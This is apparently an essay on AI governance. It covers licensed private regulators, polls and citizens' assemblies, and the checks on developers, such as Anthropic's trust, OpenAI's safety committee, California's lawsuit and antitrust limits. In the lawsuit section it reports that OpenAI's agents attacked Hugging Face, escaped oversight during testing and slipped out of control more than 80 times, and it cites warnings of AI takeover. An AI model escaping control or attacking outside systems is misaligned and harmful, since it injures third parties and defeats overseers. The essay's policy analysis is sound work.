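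The phone comparison is only partly convincing. A phone company carries a criminal's plan without improving it, but a model might supply the missing step. The protection would also excuse ordinary negligence. If a criminal used a certified model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have to prove something worse to recover anything from the developer. Ball suggests limits, such as weakening or removing the protection when damage exceeds $500 million. He would also leave developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, so a case like the Hugging Face break-in could still go to court.

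The offer attracts developers only if they fear being sued. Where courts rarely hold a developer liable for its customers' crimes, protection from such lawsuits is worth little and few companies will join. To get more companies to join, a legislature might first have to make the liability rules stricter.

The mass loss of protection in step 6 is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient regulator. Whether it would work depends on how likely and how costly that loss is, compared with what developers save under lenient rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient regulator saves a developer $40 million a year and that losing protection would cost it $500 million. The developer is still better off on average with the lenient regulator unless that regulator's chance of losing its licence is more than 40 ÷ 500, or 8% a year. A commission that almost never revokes licences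 would therefore not deter developers.

There are also very few frontier developers. If five of them were spread across three regulators, losing one client could cost a regulator half its income. If all five chose the same regulator, the commission might not dare to revoke its licence, because that would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

### SB 813 and Google's proposal

California considered a version of this idea in SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was then a fellow, supported the bill. The attorney general would have licensed private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", and certified developers would have received some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. In a later version, a new state commission would have done the licensing, and the private bodies were called "independent verification organizations".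 The legislature passed SB 53 in 2025 but did not finish work on SB 813 that year.

Google wants a single national body instead of a market. Industry would fund this Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), and the government would supervise it. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, a developer would certify its own compliance to FARO before releasing a "significantly more capable" model. Google presents this as an alternative to letting officials block releases at their discretion. Established audit firms would check each developer every year, at first mainly on whether it had followed its own stated process.

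With only one regulator, developers couldn't choose a more lenient one, and money from industry could solve CAISI's funding problem. But FARO's first audits would have the same weakness as those in Illinois, since a developer with an undemanding process could pass. FARO would also need a real penalty for false certification. Otherwise, self-certification would add little to the frameworks that developers already publish.

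### What happened in older industries

Credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies they rate, are the worst precedent for Ball's market. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, which became worse at predicting which companies would default.

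In 2006, Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) the power to revoke a credit rating agency's registration, but prohibited it from regulating how agencies reach their ratings. Ball would similarly deny his AI commission broad power to write rules. The SEC has never revoked the registration of any of the three big agencies, even after the mortgage ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI commission would revoke a large private regulator's licence. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to use.

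FINRA, the securities industry's own regulator, is closer to Google's plan. Stockbrokers who deal with the public generally have to join, their fees pay for it, and the SEC approves its rules. Its predecessor, the NASD, also owned the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994, finance professors William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted many leading stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' profit on each trade high. Two years later, the SEC concluded that the NASD had failed to police the dealers and made it separate its regulatory work from the market.

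The system was eventually corrected because anyone could study the prices and the SEC was able to force a change. To check on FARO, outsiders would need similar public data, such as test results published in a common format. A government supervisor that saw only the certificates would probably miss the same things FARO did.

The FAA relies partly on aircraft manufacturers' own employees to check designs, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the MAX crashes, congressional investigators published a 2016 survey in which 39% of the Boeing staff who responded reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work and prohibits managers from interfering with them. The FAA also took back the job of signing off on each new MAX, which it could do because it still employed its own inspectors. CAISI, with its small budget, would struggle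 to take over from a private regulator that failed.

Private regulation has a better record in American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They believed one more serious accident could shut them all down, and a government regulator was ready to step in if the institute failed. The mass loss of protection that Ball proposes would give AI developers a similar shared interest. But most of the nuclear companies had local monopolies and could share what they learned without helping a rival. AI developers compete fiercely, and an accident at one might bring customers to another.

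### When competition helps

Competition between regulators is most likely to raise standards when the people who choose the regulator also suffer from a bad choice. An insurer that has to pay for cyberattacks would want a regulator that prevents them. A developer with legal protection against claims over misuse has much less reason to care, and would look for the cheapest certificate.

It also helps if outsiders can measure the results. Ball suggests that legislators could eventually judge private regulators by the number of harmful incidents involving the companies they certify. This could work for common harms such as fraud. It would work badly for catastrophes, because even a lax regulator could go ten years without one, and it would be cheaper than a strict regulator.

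Regulators can compete more safely if they don't set the standard themselves. American workplaces generally have to use electrical equipment that a recognised laboratory has approved. The government decides which laboratories qualify and which published safety standards they may test against. The laboratories compete on price, speed and service, but a manufacturer can't get an easier standard by switching between them. Frontier AI has few agreed tests that could be used this way, so regulators licensed today would mostly compete over the standard itself. A commission could start by opening competition in areas that auditors can already check, such as who can copy a model's weights, and add others as it publishes minimum standards for them.

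## Giving the public a say

Regulators, standards committees and AI companies decide how much danger other people should live with. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. Many people may agree, but Austin points out that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

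Different ways of involving the public give people very different amounts of influence. A poll collects the opinions people already have, while deliberation gives them information and time to argue before they answer. Neither gives the public power unless somebody must act on the result.

### What people tell pollsters

Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls.

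| Poll (2026) | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should AI companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast |
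| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down |

Quinnipiac and CBS offered almost the same four choices in polls about a week apart, but 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose to stop, compared with 12% of CBS's. Quinnipiac's wording made stopping sound temporary and gave a reason for it. The pollsters also reached people in different ways, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

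People's answers also depend on the alternative they are offered. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* tested two replies to the same argument for building more data centres. The reply about protecting consumers and the environment did 40 points better than the one about simply slowing or stopping construction.

In a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll that Austin cites, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause to put safeguards in place. Austin describes the pause as covering both AI development and data centre construction. People could support it because they fear losing control of AI or because they fear higher electricity bills, so the 63% doesn't measure how many want to stop the training of frontier models.

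Support for caution also depends on whether the question mentions the possibility of falling behind. In December 2025, 80% of voters told Fox News they preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll that asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. Respondents were split, although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

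Poll results vary even more on who should be in charge. In the same Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters, 28% chose the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The industry came first, but 61% chose some part of government. Asked about a bipartisan government agency in a Harvard poll, 74% of voters wanted one, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026).

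In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 52% of 1,330 adults wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead. But Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports that voters trust the states more than the federal government to regulate AI, by more than three to one. Public Citizen is a campaign group, and it asked about trust rather than who should lead. A person could distrust the present administration and still think the country needs one set of rules.

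People may also hold their opinions on AI fairly weakly. In May, 77% of voters told Fox News that federal regulation was extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Yet when a September poll asked 1,502 registered voters which of 13 issues they cared about, AI came last (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). Voters in that poll wanted the American public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. However, a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll, and voters would probably have preferred almost any alternative to billionaires.

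These polls are good evidence that most Americans want more caution and a role for government, but they are much less useful to an official choosing a threshold. An official who knows that 64% of people think AI is developing too fast still doesn't know whether they would accept a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster.

### Consultations run by AI companies

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers merged and reworded the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with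 those in the one Anthropic had written itself.

Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Hélène Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model. It did in this experiment, but similar principles might have worked as well, whoever wrote them.

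The project had a small effect on the product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, notes that a small internal team, with input from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for. But the survey covered only customers, and Anthropic didn't have to act on the answers.

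OpenAI also began funding work on public input in 2023, with grants of $100,000 each to ten teams that designed ways to collect public views on AI. Almost 1,000 teams applied. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support.

OpenAI's next effort had a more direct effect. In August 2025, it published a study in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked answers to contentious questions and explained their choices. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI said that participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, it changed some passages but rejected other changes. For example, participants were fairly comfortable with political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the danger of mass political targeting.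 That may well have been wise, but it shows that participants were only advising OpenAI, which kept the final decision.

Meta came closer to real deliberation. In 2022, it brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. It held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, both on generative AI and each with more than 1,000 people.

All these projects dealt with how a product should treat its users. None asked the public whether a company should release a model with dangerous hacking abilities, or how much risk the company may impose on people who never use the model.

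### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot, who study a question and recommend an answer. Climate Assembly UK, which Parliament commissioned in 2019, is a typical example:

1. The organisers sent letters to 30,000 randomly chosen households, and about 1,750 people volunteered.
2. A computer picked 110 of them to match the population in age, education, region and other respects. It also matched the public's level of concern about climate change, so that people already worried about it didn't fill the room.
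3. Over several weekends, members heard from experts and campaigners with different views and questioned them.
4. They discussed the options in small groups, with facilitators to stop a few people from dominating.
5. They voted by secret ballot, and the organisers published the results.

Step 2 matters because only about 6% of the households produced a volunteer. Matching corrects for characteristics that the organisers measure, but volunteers may still have more free time or more interest in politics than their neighbours.

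Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American version for AI. A representative council of 100 people would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. It would select three AI constitutions from a pool drawn partly from frontier developers.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for a global assembly on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). In August 2026, Landemore worried that there might not be time for one and proposed a process with three tiers. AI companies would first use their chatbots to consult hundreds of millions of people and draft a short statement of what they want from AI. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could change or replace the draft. Like the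 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the result would have moral weight but no court to enforce it.

The first tier would be quick, but it would rely on the companies' models to summarise what everyone said. Landemore acknowledges this danger and cites a comparison by The Economist, which found that 25 frontier models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries and tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than exists in the world.

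In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Audrey Tang (September 2026) proposed an assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. They think the United States and China are in a "stag hunt". In this game, hunters who cooperate catch a stag, but each can leave to catch a hare alone, and then the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only after losing trust in the others.

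Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country gets 4 if both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 3 if it races, whatever its rival does. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it expects 4p from slowing down, so it should slow down only if p is above 75%. Evidence that the rival is keeping its word raises p, so trust can solve the problem without a world government.

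Landemore and Tang argue that this trust requires verification and a witness that every side believes. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification, but they can't reassure a rival government, because the company they evaluate brings them in and writes the thresholds they use. An assembly that represented humanity might be a more believable witness.

Their argument depends on both governments valuing a shared slowdown more than a lead. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each country would want to race even if it fully trusted the other, and a witness wouldn't help. Hendrix quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests Trump puts a high value on racing alone. Landemore and Tang would reply that a lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but governments would have to believe this before an assembly could reassure them.

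Representing humanity is also hard with a small group. If 100 people were drawn at random from around the world, there would be about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none came from a given country with 1% of the world's population. A larger assembly would help, but it would need more interpreters and more time. Its Chinese and American members would also have to be able to speak freely, which their governments could prevent.

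Austin argues that any system for governing AI must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. The White House accord does badly on these tests because a few executives and officials negotiated it privately. Anthropic's 2023 project does reasonably well on the first two, since it recruited a broad sample of Americans and published the results, but participants had no remedy if Anthropic ignored them. A global assembly could pass the first two tests if it were large enough and met in public. Accountability is harder, because nobody can vote out members chosen by lot. Voters can remove elected legislators, which is a good reason to let an assembly advise them rather than take over from them.

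### What assemblies on other subjects achieved

The most obvious objection to asking ordinary people about frontier AI is that they don't understand it. A South Korean case is useful because it involved a dangerous technology and a real decision. In 2017, the government paused construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and promised to follow the recommendation of a panel of citizens. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power both contributed to the briefing material. About 36% of participants were undecided at the start. After a month of study and a three-day meeting, the 471 who finished voted 59.5% to 40.5% to complete the reactors, and the government resumed construction.

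The participants heard experts disagree, then decided whether the benefits justified the risks. They didn't check the engineering, and didn't need to. The same decision would be harder for AI, because experts know far less about how a frontier model might fail than about how a reactor might. But legislators and chief executives face that uncertainty too.

The vote also went against President Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned on cancelling the reactors. This offers some reassurance that organisers don't always get the result they want. A 2016 citizens' jury in South Australia does too. The state government was considering storing foreign nuclear waste for profit, but two-thirds of the roughly 330 jurors rejected the idea, partly because they distrusted the evidence behind the economic case. The government later dropped it.

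Organisers can still influence the outcome by choosing the question. Members of the proposed American council could select constitutions but not write one, and experts from government and industry would prepare the members' training. If every constitution in the pool left release decisions to developers, the council couldn't choose anything else. Letting members call their own witnesses and add options would reduce this problem.

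Secrecy is more difficult. An assembly can't publicly examine a working method for making a pathogen, and companies will want to protect their trade secrets. American criminal courts partly solve this problem by letting a judge approve an unclassified summary of secret evidence for the jury. An assembly could similarly learn that a model succeeded in six of ten simulated attacks without seeing how. It would have to trust whoever wrote the summary, and the South Australian jurors show what can happen when people lack that trust.

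Assemblies are slow, though sometimes faster than critics suggest. The Korean process took about three months, and the French Citizens' Convention for Climate took seven weekends over roughly nine months. Either would be quick compared with developing a consensus standard, but far too slow for responding to an AI system that is attacking a hospital. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* suggests that slowing decisions down a little can make them safer and more legitimate, which is more convincing for a long-term limit than for an emergency.

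The record is weakest on whether governments act on the public's proposals. The French convention's 150 members made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". In February 2021, the members gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for taking their proposals into account.

Canada held assemblies on a subject closer to AI, the regulation of online platforms. They called for a digital regulator and an ombudsperson, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A 2024 government bill would have created similar offices, but it died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025.

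The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that researchers pay too much attention to temporary groups chosen by lot and should study the lasting publics that shape how people act together. An assembly disbands after its final weekend, but AI companies keep lobbying. Unions, campaign groups and political parties can continue to apply pressure.

A permanent assembly would partly address this problem. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a citizens' council, chosen by lot, that selects topics for assemblies and follows up on their recommendations. The regional parliament must debate the recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. For an assembly on AI, a similar duty to reply by a fixed date would be easier to win than a promise to follow its recommendations, and would make its members harder to ignore quietly.

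### Which decisions suit the public

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident. Officials should choose the response in an emergency, but an assembly could help set the limits on their powers in advance.

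The table applies this division to the seven decisions involved in calling a model safe.

| Decision | Suits public judgement? | What the public could do |
|---|---|---|
| Define the danger | Yes, with expert help | Say which harms matter; experts add dangers that people may not know about |
| Set the threshold | Partly | Choose the acceptable level of risk; experts turn it into test results |
| Test | No | Insist that somebody independent does it |
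| Release or withhold | Rarely, for a single model | Set the rule in advance and review past decisions |
| Grant access | Not individual applications | Decide which groups should come first and what reasons justify a refusal |
| Write shared standards | Only the value judgements | Decide questions such as how much unequal treatment is tolerable |
| Amend or overrule | Partly | Recommend changes that a legislature must answer |

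The best place for an assembly to start would be setting the acceptable level of risk. This is a question of values that legislators have mostly left to companies, and an assembly could work on it for several months without delaying any particular release. Members could compare limits from other industries, such as the British nuclear limit of one in 10,000 a year, and hear what patients or software defenders would lose under a stricter limit. Even if members disagreed, publishing the split and the reasons on each side would give a legislature much more to work with than a poll about whether AI is moving too fast.

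## Who can overrule the deciders

An assembly can advise a developer or an official, but someone else must be able to overrule them if they ignore good advice. The table lists the main checks in the United States.

| Who can object | What they can reverse | How fast | Have they done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | The board's membership and, through the board, almost any company decision | Days if directors agree; longer if the trust has to replace them | No publicly known case over a release |
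| OpenAI's safety committee | A planned release | Before launch | No publicly known case |
| Staff | Nothing formally | Days, if enough of them threaten to leave | Yes, in 2023, when they brought back a dismissed chief executive |
| A state attorney general, in court | Business practices | Months to years | California's case against OpenAI is pending |
| Customers and competition authorities, in court | Agreements between developers | Years, though fear of a lawsuit can deter companies at once | No known ruling on an AI safety agreement |
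| Developers suing the government | Official orders | Weeks for a temporary ruling, six months or more for a final one | Anthropic won one case and lost another in 2026 |

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. According to Fortune's account of the filing, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, so they can give away most of their equity, as they have pledged to do, and still outvote everyone else.

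The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that supervoting shares are common in technology companies and are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure. That could help safety by stopping investors from forcing the company to release a model sooner, but it also stops them from forcing the company to be more cautious.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a plan for five voting trustees to elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. Because the trust serves a purpose rather than particular people, it has no ordinary beneficiaries to complain if the trustees do nothing.

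Suppose Dario Amodei wants to release a model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. The dispute might go like this:

1. The trustees find out. The 2023 terms gave them advance notice of certain key board actions, but a release that the chief executive approves alone might not be one of them.
2. They try to persuade the directors. Shareholders don't normally vote on releases, so the founders' 50.1% doesn't help them here. A majority of the board could tell Amodei to wait, or dismiss him.
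3. If the directors support Amodei, the trustees replace the ones they elected. The model might be on sale by then, but a new board could withdraw it because Anthropic keeps the weights.
4. The founders try to change the trust's powers, which have no end date but can be amended. Their chances depend on how many votes an amendment needs. If it needed 75%, to invent a figure, the founders would have 50.1% and would need about half of the remaining votes.

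The trust would probably win a dispute over a single release if it heard about the plan in time and its directors were willing to oppose executives they work with. It might not win a longer dispute over its own powers.

The founders could also threaten to leave and take the staff with them. The filing may make that threat riskier to carry out, because the founders lose their special vote if fewer than three of them remain in their holding company for 90 days.

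### OpenAI's safety committee

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company that builds OpenAI's models. When OpenAI adopted this structure in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release, even one that the company's own thresholds allowed. This power is more direct than the Anthropic trust's, because the committee can stop a single model without dismissing anyone.

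The committee is less independent than it may appear. At the start, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, although the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not. A director who had helped the company plan a product could later have to decide, on behalf of the nonprofit, whether to stop it.

*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that OpenAI board member Paul Christiano warned of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. But it isn't clear whether the committee has ever used its power or had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

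It also can't stop something the company hasn't noticed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI, by its own account, didn't learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it days later.

The clearest test of a board's power over an AI developer came in November 2023, when the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had removed him soon left the board. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but they couldn't run the company without its staff. Anthropic's trustees might have the same trouble if they tried to overrule a popular founder.

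### Staff who leave or speak out

The 2023 revolt shows that staff can reverse a decision in days if almost all of them act together. But they won't necessarily use this power in favour of caution. In this case, they defended the chief executive against the board that was supposed to restrain him.

One person who resigns has much less influence. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Yoshua Bengio then urged safety-minded staff at the leading developers to leave. If they did, the public would learn more about the companies' problems, but fewer people inside would press for fixes.

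Kornbluh writes that Anthropic's public offering would leave hundreds of employees with more than $100 million each. Employees that rich can afford to resign, but a warning that delays a product could reduce the value of their shares.

Whistleblowing is useful mainly because it gives evidence to someone with more power. SB 53 protects some employee whistleblowers in California, but it doesn't let them stop a release. The state's complaint against OpenAI quotes a warning from current and former employees that rapid progress could lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". A judge may be able to act on such a warning even if the company didn't.

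### California against OpenAI

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls on 16 November 2026. State officials had decided that the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, but Attorney General Rob Bonta could still use two broader laws. Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's safety, and the state's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices.

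The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its models while testing them, assured the public that it was supervising the tests closely, and then for weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to remove the danger, change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the risky conduct, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

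OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem every major developer has identified. It said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, and had worked constructively with Bonta's office. In its complaint, the state disputes that OpenAI worked constructively, saying the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more, so the state could learn a great deal before any verdict.

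Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but a final result could take much longer. In 2000, Santa Clara County in California sued lead paint makers in a case that came to depend on the same public nuisance law. The case settled in 2019 for $305 million.

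If the case reaches judgment, a judge could well define reasonable safeguards. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta's version of the rule: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards." A court order would have to be more specific than "proper safeguards" for OpenAI to know how to obey it. The judge might, for example, ban internet access during hacking tests.

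The judge would probably ask what other developers do, which again lets a handful of companies determine what counts as good practice. OpenAI's point that every developer has this problem could help it. But courts don't have to accept an industry's habits. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a tugboat company lost two barges in a storm after its tugs, which had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the company responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

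The deception claim is easier to judge, since a court can compare what OpenAI said about its tests with what it did. But it has the same weakness as SB 53, because a company can avoid such claims by promising less. The nuisance claim doesn't have that weakness, but it is less certain to succeed. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, holding that public nuisance law did not cover how a company makes and sells a lawful product. California's courts have read their state's law more broadly, and OpenAI's tests weren't a product for sale, so the state has a better chance than Oklahoma did.

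A settlement is also quite possible. OpenAI and the attorney general would then negotiate the safeguards, which would bind only OpenAI. Other developers would probably study the terms, which is another way one company's practices could become the standard.

Four nonprofits want much more. Four days before Bonta sued, they filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business. They argue that no reliable method exists to control these systems. If a judge agreed, it would be hard to say which safeguards were enough, so the logical ruling would be to order the companies to stop. But a single state judge may be reluctant to halt most of a national industry. Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must also show that they themselves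 lost money or property.

Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. For instance, the nonprofits quote Anthropic's amended share filing on the possibility that the whole insurance industry couldn't cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Companies should be accountable for risks they knew about, but if disclosing those risks mainly leads to lawsuits, their lawyers will advise them to say less. A court could reduce this effect by giving companies credit for acting on their own warnings.

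### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law can stop developers from agreeing to take a safer course. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer is free to delay a model on its own, as Anthropic did in November. But if four developers agree to delay, customers can't buy from any that would otherwise have gone ahead. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit what they sell.

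Companies that agree to limit competition may break the law even if their intentions are good. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that cheap engineering would make buildings dangerous. The court reasoned that the law assumes competition is good for customers, so companies can't justify an agreement by claiming that it isn't. An agreement to slow research can be illegal too. In 1969, the US government sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to hold back equipment that would reduce pollution, and they settled.

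A joint safety rule is less risky than a joint pause, but companies can abuse such a rule to keep out a competitor. In the 1980s, steel producers packed a meeting of a standards organisation with new members, who voted against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. A plastics company sued, and the Supreme Court refused to give the steel producers antitrust immunity. The case gives smaller AI developers good reason to be wary when the leading companies offer to write safety rules.

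*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that companies may avoid such collaboration for fear of an investigation. A Lawfare article adds that the mere perception that authorities might act can deter a cautious company. A coordinated pause is harder still to defend. After Anthropic raised the idea in June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that competition law might prevent it.

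Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, the Associated Press reported that month. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The suit looks weak if speeches are the only evidence, because companies may lawfully ask the government for a slowdown and courts generally want proof of an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Private messages showing that the companies had agreed who would stop and when would make the case much stronger. Customers who win such a case can recover three times their losses.

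Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work didn't have to wait for one. They may both be right, since a developer can publish its own test results without a waiver but might well need one to agree with other companies on a date to stop training.

In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly. They call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies allowed to discuss release dates in private could use the same meetings to protect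 their profits.

However, guidance tells companies when the authorities are likely to sue, but it doesn't bind private customers like the subscribers who sued in September. Government encouragement doesn't solve this either. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and encouraged their plan to support prices. The White House and leading AI companies have since released a voluntary joint commitment. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) describes it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, but the commitment could create similar legal risks if the companies used it to agree on when to release models.

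Congress could pass a narrow exemption for sharing test methods, warnings and incident reports. The *Lawfare* article suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks. To prevent abuse, an official could attend the meetings and publish a summary, and the exemption could exclude prices and release dates and expire after a few years. It would be better for Congress to impose a pause by law, because the companies would then be obeying a public rule and wouldn't need an agreement with one another.

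### Limits on the government

The government can overrule every developer, so someone needs to be able to overrule the government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued this since June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) called the ban an exercise of arbitrary power. *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression, and that limiting this power is as urgent as restraining the companies.

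An official who can punish a company at will may not need to give an order. If a developer can lose its government contracts for criticising a policy, it may stay quiet or train its model to give answers that officials like. People who share few of Cato's views on regulation have similar concerns. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble and McSherry (2026) call the administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst.

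Thomas Lee, a law professor at Fordham University, argues against giving AI developers constitutional rights in disputes over military contracts, in an article presented by Legal Theory Blog's *Lee on Constitutional Rights for Frontier AI Companies* (2026). His argument has some merit, because the government has to be free to choose its suppliers, and a company that can turn every lost contract into a free-speech case would be hard to replace. But a court can leave the government free to change suppliers and still block a wider ban like the one Hegseth announced in February.

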